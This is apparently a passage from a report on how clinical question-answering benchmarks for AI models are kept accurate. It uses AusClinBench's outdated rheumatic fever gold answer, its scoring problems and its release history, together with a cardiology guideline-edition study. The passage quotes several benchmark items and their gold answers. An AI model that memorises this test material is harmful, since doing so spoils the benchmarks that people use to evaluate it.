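*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian rules of this kind. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all 142 items: 52 about billing, 33 about immunisation and screening, 24 about subsidised medicines, 20 about warning signs that need urgent care and 13 about the medical regulator's requirements. In one item, a practice wants to quote genuine patient reviews on its website. The gold answer is that the law forbids this, with a maximum penalty of $60,000 for an individual.

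For each item, Epstein stored the source's web address, the date of access, the exact sentence that supports the gold answer, and the date from which the rule applies. A program later revisits the source and checks that the sentence is still there. Few of the benchmarks described so far keep such a complete record.

Each model answered every item twice, once from the question alone and once with the relevant rule supplied. Epstein counted 791 pairs of answers with at least one error, and in 684 of them the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. Models could therefore usually apply a rule they were given but often lacked the current one. The results suggest that most of the gold answers follow from the rules Epstein quoted, but they cannot show that those rules are current.

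#### The rheumatic fever item

Acute rheumatic fever is an immune reaction to a streptococcal infection and can damage the heart valves. Patients receive penicillin injections every 28 days for years to prevent another episode. In one item, the model must give the minimum length of this treatment for an Aboriginal teenager who has had one episode without heart disease.

Epstein's gold answer, that treatment should last 10 years or until age 21, came from a 2017 review by Ralph, Noonan and colleagues, *Prescribing for people with acute rheumatic fever*. In 2020, a new edition of the Australian guideline halved the minimum to five years from the most recent episode, although treatment must still continue until at least age 21. A patient whose only episode was at 15 could now stop treatment at 21 instead of 25, and would need about 52 fewer injections.

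The gold answer was still the 2017 one, so 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer and eight were marked right for giving the old one. Epstein noticed the error while analysing the results on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, and corrected it in release 1.4.1 on 23 October 2026. After rescoring, 18 models were marked right. The nineteenth had given the right number of years but had also declined to answer.

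The automatic check probably missed the error because it looks for changes to the quoted page. The 2017 review is a finished article, and its sentence about 10 years is still online. The check could not detect that a different document had replaced the advice. A person might have noticed, because the review mentions a new edition of the guideline, expected in 2018. *Therapeutics for rheumatic fever and rheumatic heart disease* (Ralph and Currie, 2022) later reported the shorter treatment in the same journal.

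Searching the new guideline for the old wording might not have helped either, because the old rule still appears there for a different diagnosis. Menzies School of Health Research's *Australian guideline for the prevention, diagnosis and management of acute rheumatic fever* (2025) recommends at least 10 years or until age 21 for patients who have had rheumatic fever and have mild valve disease.

Giving the models the rule could not reveal the error, because Epstein had given them the 2017 text, and a model that followed it correctly would have reproduced the outdated answer.

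#### When most models disagree with the gold answer

In this case the majority of models were right and the gold answer was wrong. The opposite happened on an item about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models missed it, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. All 28 answered correctly when given the current rule. Epstein concludes that agreement between models is no evidence for or against a gold answer. That is slightly too strong. Widespread disagreement with a gold answer is still a good reason to look up the source, though only the source can show whether the answer is correct.

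#### How two more errors would change the verdict

Epstein tested whether the best model's accuracy exceeds 95%. Models pass if the leader's whole 95% interval lies above that threshold and fail if the whole interval lies below it. The leader, GPT-6 Astra Pro, matched 127 of 137 gold answers (92.7%), with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result is undecided. Epstein raised the threshold from 90% after seeing earlier results, but the result would also be undecided at 90%.

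Epstein warns that two wrong gold answers among those 127 would change the verdict. The leader would then have 125 correct answers and an interval of 85.3% to 94.9%, so models would fail. If each of the 127 had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least two errors would be about 36%. The real risk may be lower because a strong model is less likely to match a wrong gold answer. For instance, GPT-6 Astra Pro gained a point from the rheumatic fever correction.

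All the gold answers are still one doctor's reading of the rules. Epstein plans to have two fellows of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners review them, but they had not done so by the October report. Epstein also suggests adding a pharmacist and a billing specialist, which makes sense because subsidies and billing account for more than half of the items.

#### Correct answers in the wrong words

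The scoring program required an exact match, so an answer could also fail because of its wording or punctuation. The program rejected "the entire limb" because the recorded answer had no "the" and had an underscore between the words, and it rejected a number range written with a longer dash.

Epstein found the problem by reading answers to items that models had missed both with and without the rule. There were 168 such pairs. Epstein gave eleven items a fixed list of options, in two batches, and ran every model on them again. After the second batch, which had nine items, the number of pairs fell from 168 to 77, and every model's score rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points.

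Part of the rise may have come from the options, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Ignoring differences in capitals, underscores, dashes and opening articles would have let only 25 of the 107 failed pairs on those nine items pass. Most of the others were paraphrases, which a person would have to judge. Having a clinician mark the original answers would have separated the effect of wording from that of the options.

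#### Questions the guideline leaves open

Five immunisation items cover points on which the guideline deliberately gives no directive, and the gold answer is to say so. Their case descriptions are complete, unlike those of items where the model should abstain because a test result or image is missing. Models still gave a directive in 115 of 140 answers (82%).

A model that never commits to an answer would score well on these items alone. Epstein therefore paired each with a settled question on the same topic, and models got both right in only 23 of 140 cases. Five items are too few to rank models, but the pairing is a good idea for any benchmark that rewards abstention.

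These gold answers need regular checking too, because the guideline's publisher may later make a recommendation. Epstein also moved one immunisation item from the open group to the settled group between July and September. The records of nine July models still have the old label, so their scores exclude that item.

### Answers from a different guideline edition

In the rheumatic fever case, the gold answer was older than the models' answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes cases in which the model followed a different edition of a guideline from the one used to check it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid wrote 160 questions on four European cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, and a second model split each answer into claims and checked them against passages from the guidelines.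 They repeated this three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines.

The second model initially flagged 606 claim instances as contradicting the guidelines. Each instance is one occurrence of a claim in one run with one search method. The same claim could recur, so the researchers grouped the instances into 160 audit rows, each covering one underlying claim within a question. The number of questions is also 160, by coincidence. The researchers then read and classified every flagged claim.

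| Finding | Claim instances | Audit rows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Consistent with the guideline, wrongly flagged | 235 | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| Follows a different guideline edition | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

Edition mismatches therefore made up 6.1% of the flagged instances and 5.0% of the rows. The 37 instances came from only eight distinct claims, too few to estimate how common the problem is in cardiology. The figures also exclude any old-edition claims that the second model accepted. Masimov and colleagues suspect that some of the 284 contradictions were values remembered from older guidelines, so some of these may belong with the edition mismatches. One internist confirmed the contradictions, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check of the edition mismatches.

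An answer from an old guideline edition is usually a model error if the question is about treating a patient today. But the instructions to GPT-5.4 asked for European guideline knowledge without specifying an edition, and AusClinBench's instructions ask for current Australian rules without giving a date. Stating the date and edition in the question would make it clear which answer counts as correct. Benchmark developers could then also keep an old item as a question about what doctors recommended at the time.

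### A maintenance procedure

Every gold answer first needs a dated source. AusClinBench's record is a good model, but it should also include the date a person last confirmed that no newer document had replaced the source. Where possible, the source should be the guideline itself, not an article summarising it. Lung cancer items need this check every two or three months, while once or twice a year may be enough for liver cancer. Many items will need repeated updates. In SEER-Bench, a newer set of 1,992 cancer cases from the researchers who examined MedGUIDE, the staging rules for 59.9% of the cases had changed in at least three successive revisions.

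Software can help decide which items a clinician should check first. *SentryLine* detects when an update to a cancer guideline changes a recommendation, and a benchmark team could use a similar tool to find the affected items. A model with web search could also answer every item, and a clinician could then check those where its answer differs from the gold answer. In Epstein's July tests, ten models with web search scored between 84% and 95%, even though the easiest answer to find online for some items was an outdated or foreign rule.

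Readers and model developers will notice errors the team missed, so they need a simple way to report them. A report should identify the item, propose an answer and cite a current source. Someone other than the item's writer should decide whether to change the answer, and the team should publish its reasons even when it rejects the report.

Every accepted correction belongs in a change log. An entry for the rheumatic fever item could look like this:

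| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old gold answer | 10 years or until age 21, from a 2017 review |
| New gold answer | 5 years or until age 21, whichever is longer, from the current guideline |
| New rule in force since | 2020 |
| How the error came to light | The author's analysis of results |
| Answers given without the rule | Rescored for all 28 models |
| Answers given with the 2017 rule | Set aside, awaiting a new run |
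| Effect on scores | 18 models gained a point and 8 lost one |

The team should then publish the corrected set as a numbered release and keep the old one. The checklist for medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) includes both a plan for updates and an archive of earlier versions. If each release came with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, users could confirm which version they have. Release notes should be detailed enough for outsiders to tell how the gold answers changed, which the brief notes for MedCalc-Bench's later versions are not.

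#### Rescoring stored answers

If only the gold answer changes, the team can rescore the models' stored answers without running the models again. It should score each answer against the rule that applied when the model gave it. The five-year rule was in force throughout AusClinBench's tests, so Epstein was right to rescore all 28 models. If the rule had changed on 1 September, models tested in July should have kept their points for the old answer. To rescore this way, the team needs an end date as well as a start date for each gold answer.

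If the question, the options or the supplied text changes, the model needs to be run again because it might respond differently. This may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, which is a good reason to avoid unnecessary rewording.

#### Retiring and replacing items

Maintainers should remove an item from the benchmark if the rule it tests no longer exists, the question no longer makes clinical sense, or it lacks information that nobody can restore. They should archive the item with the date and reason for its removal. They should not retire every item whose answer changes, because the benchmark would gradually lose the questions that test whether a model is up to date.

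A low score is also a poor reason to retire an item. AusClinBench at first excluded items that no model had answered correctly with or without the rule. When Epstein added 15 models, some of the excluded items were solved for the first time, so they returned to the benchmark and counted against all the older models. The returned items and a repair to two others moved the older models' scores by up to about 1.4 points, although those models had not changed.

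Replacing old items automatically is quicker but leaves the new gold answers unchecked. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* reports that 1,000 new questions from 2026 hospital admissions were about as difficult as the 508 that clinicians had approved. But the original set was also about as difficult before clinicians reviewed it and removed about a quarter of its 675 questions. Similar difficulty is useful for comparing scores over time, but it is not evidence that the new gold answers are right.

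### Correction and comparability

Every correction makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. AusClinBench's release history shows that the size of the problem depends on what changed.

| Release | Change | Comparison with the release before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15 models added, two items repaired | Not valid |
| 1.2 | Nine items given fixed options, all models run on them again | Not valid |
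| 1.3 and 1.4 | Three models added | Valid |
| 1.4.1 | One gold answer corrected, stored answers rescored | Valid after rescoring |

It is better to correct a known error and publish scores under both versions for a while. Leaving the error in place would keep the scores comparable but would continue to reward the wrong answer. The same GPT-6 Astra Pro answers, for example, scored 92.0% under release 1.4 and 92.7% under release 1.4.1, so readers can see that the model did not improve. If the questions have changed, running several models on both versions roughly shows how much of the difference comes from the benchmark.

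Small corrections can still affect close comparisons. A model that gained the rheumatic fever point rose about 1.5 percentage points relative to one that lost it. Anyone quoting a score should therefore give the release number, and check the change log before comparing scores from different releases.

### Public and held-out items

Publishing the items lets outsiders check the gold answers, but developers may then train on them, deliberately or not. Epstein published 30 items and held back the other 112. Models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public items, so the scores show no sign that publication made those items easier. But the two groups may differ in difficulty, and Epstein does not treat the comparison as a test for contamination. The unpublished items may not stay secret, because Epstein sent them to three Claude models through a service without controls on data collection.

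Withholding items makes a result harder to challenge. OpenEvidence called the data behind the *Nature Medicine* comparison contaminated partly because the researchers had not released the clinicians' questions, according to EMARKETER. Withholding questions actually protects against contamination, but the company had a legitimate interest in seeing how its product had lost points. But publishing items does not guarantee that others will check the answers. The rheumatic fever item was public, yet its own author found the error.

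A benchmark's developers can keep most of its items private and still allow some outside scrutiny. Independent clinicians could review the private items under a confidentiality agreement, and the developers could publish items in full once they retire them. They could also list their sources, with editions and dates, without revealing the questions. A specialist who saw a 2017 review on that list could have pointed out that a newer guideline had replaced it.
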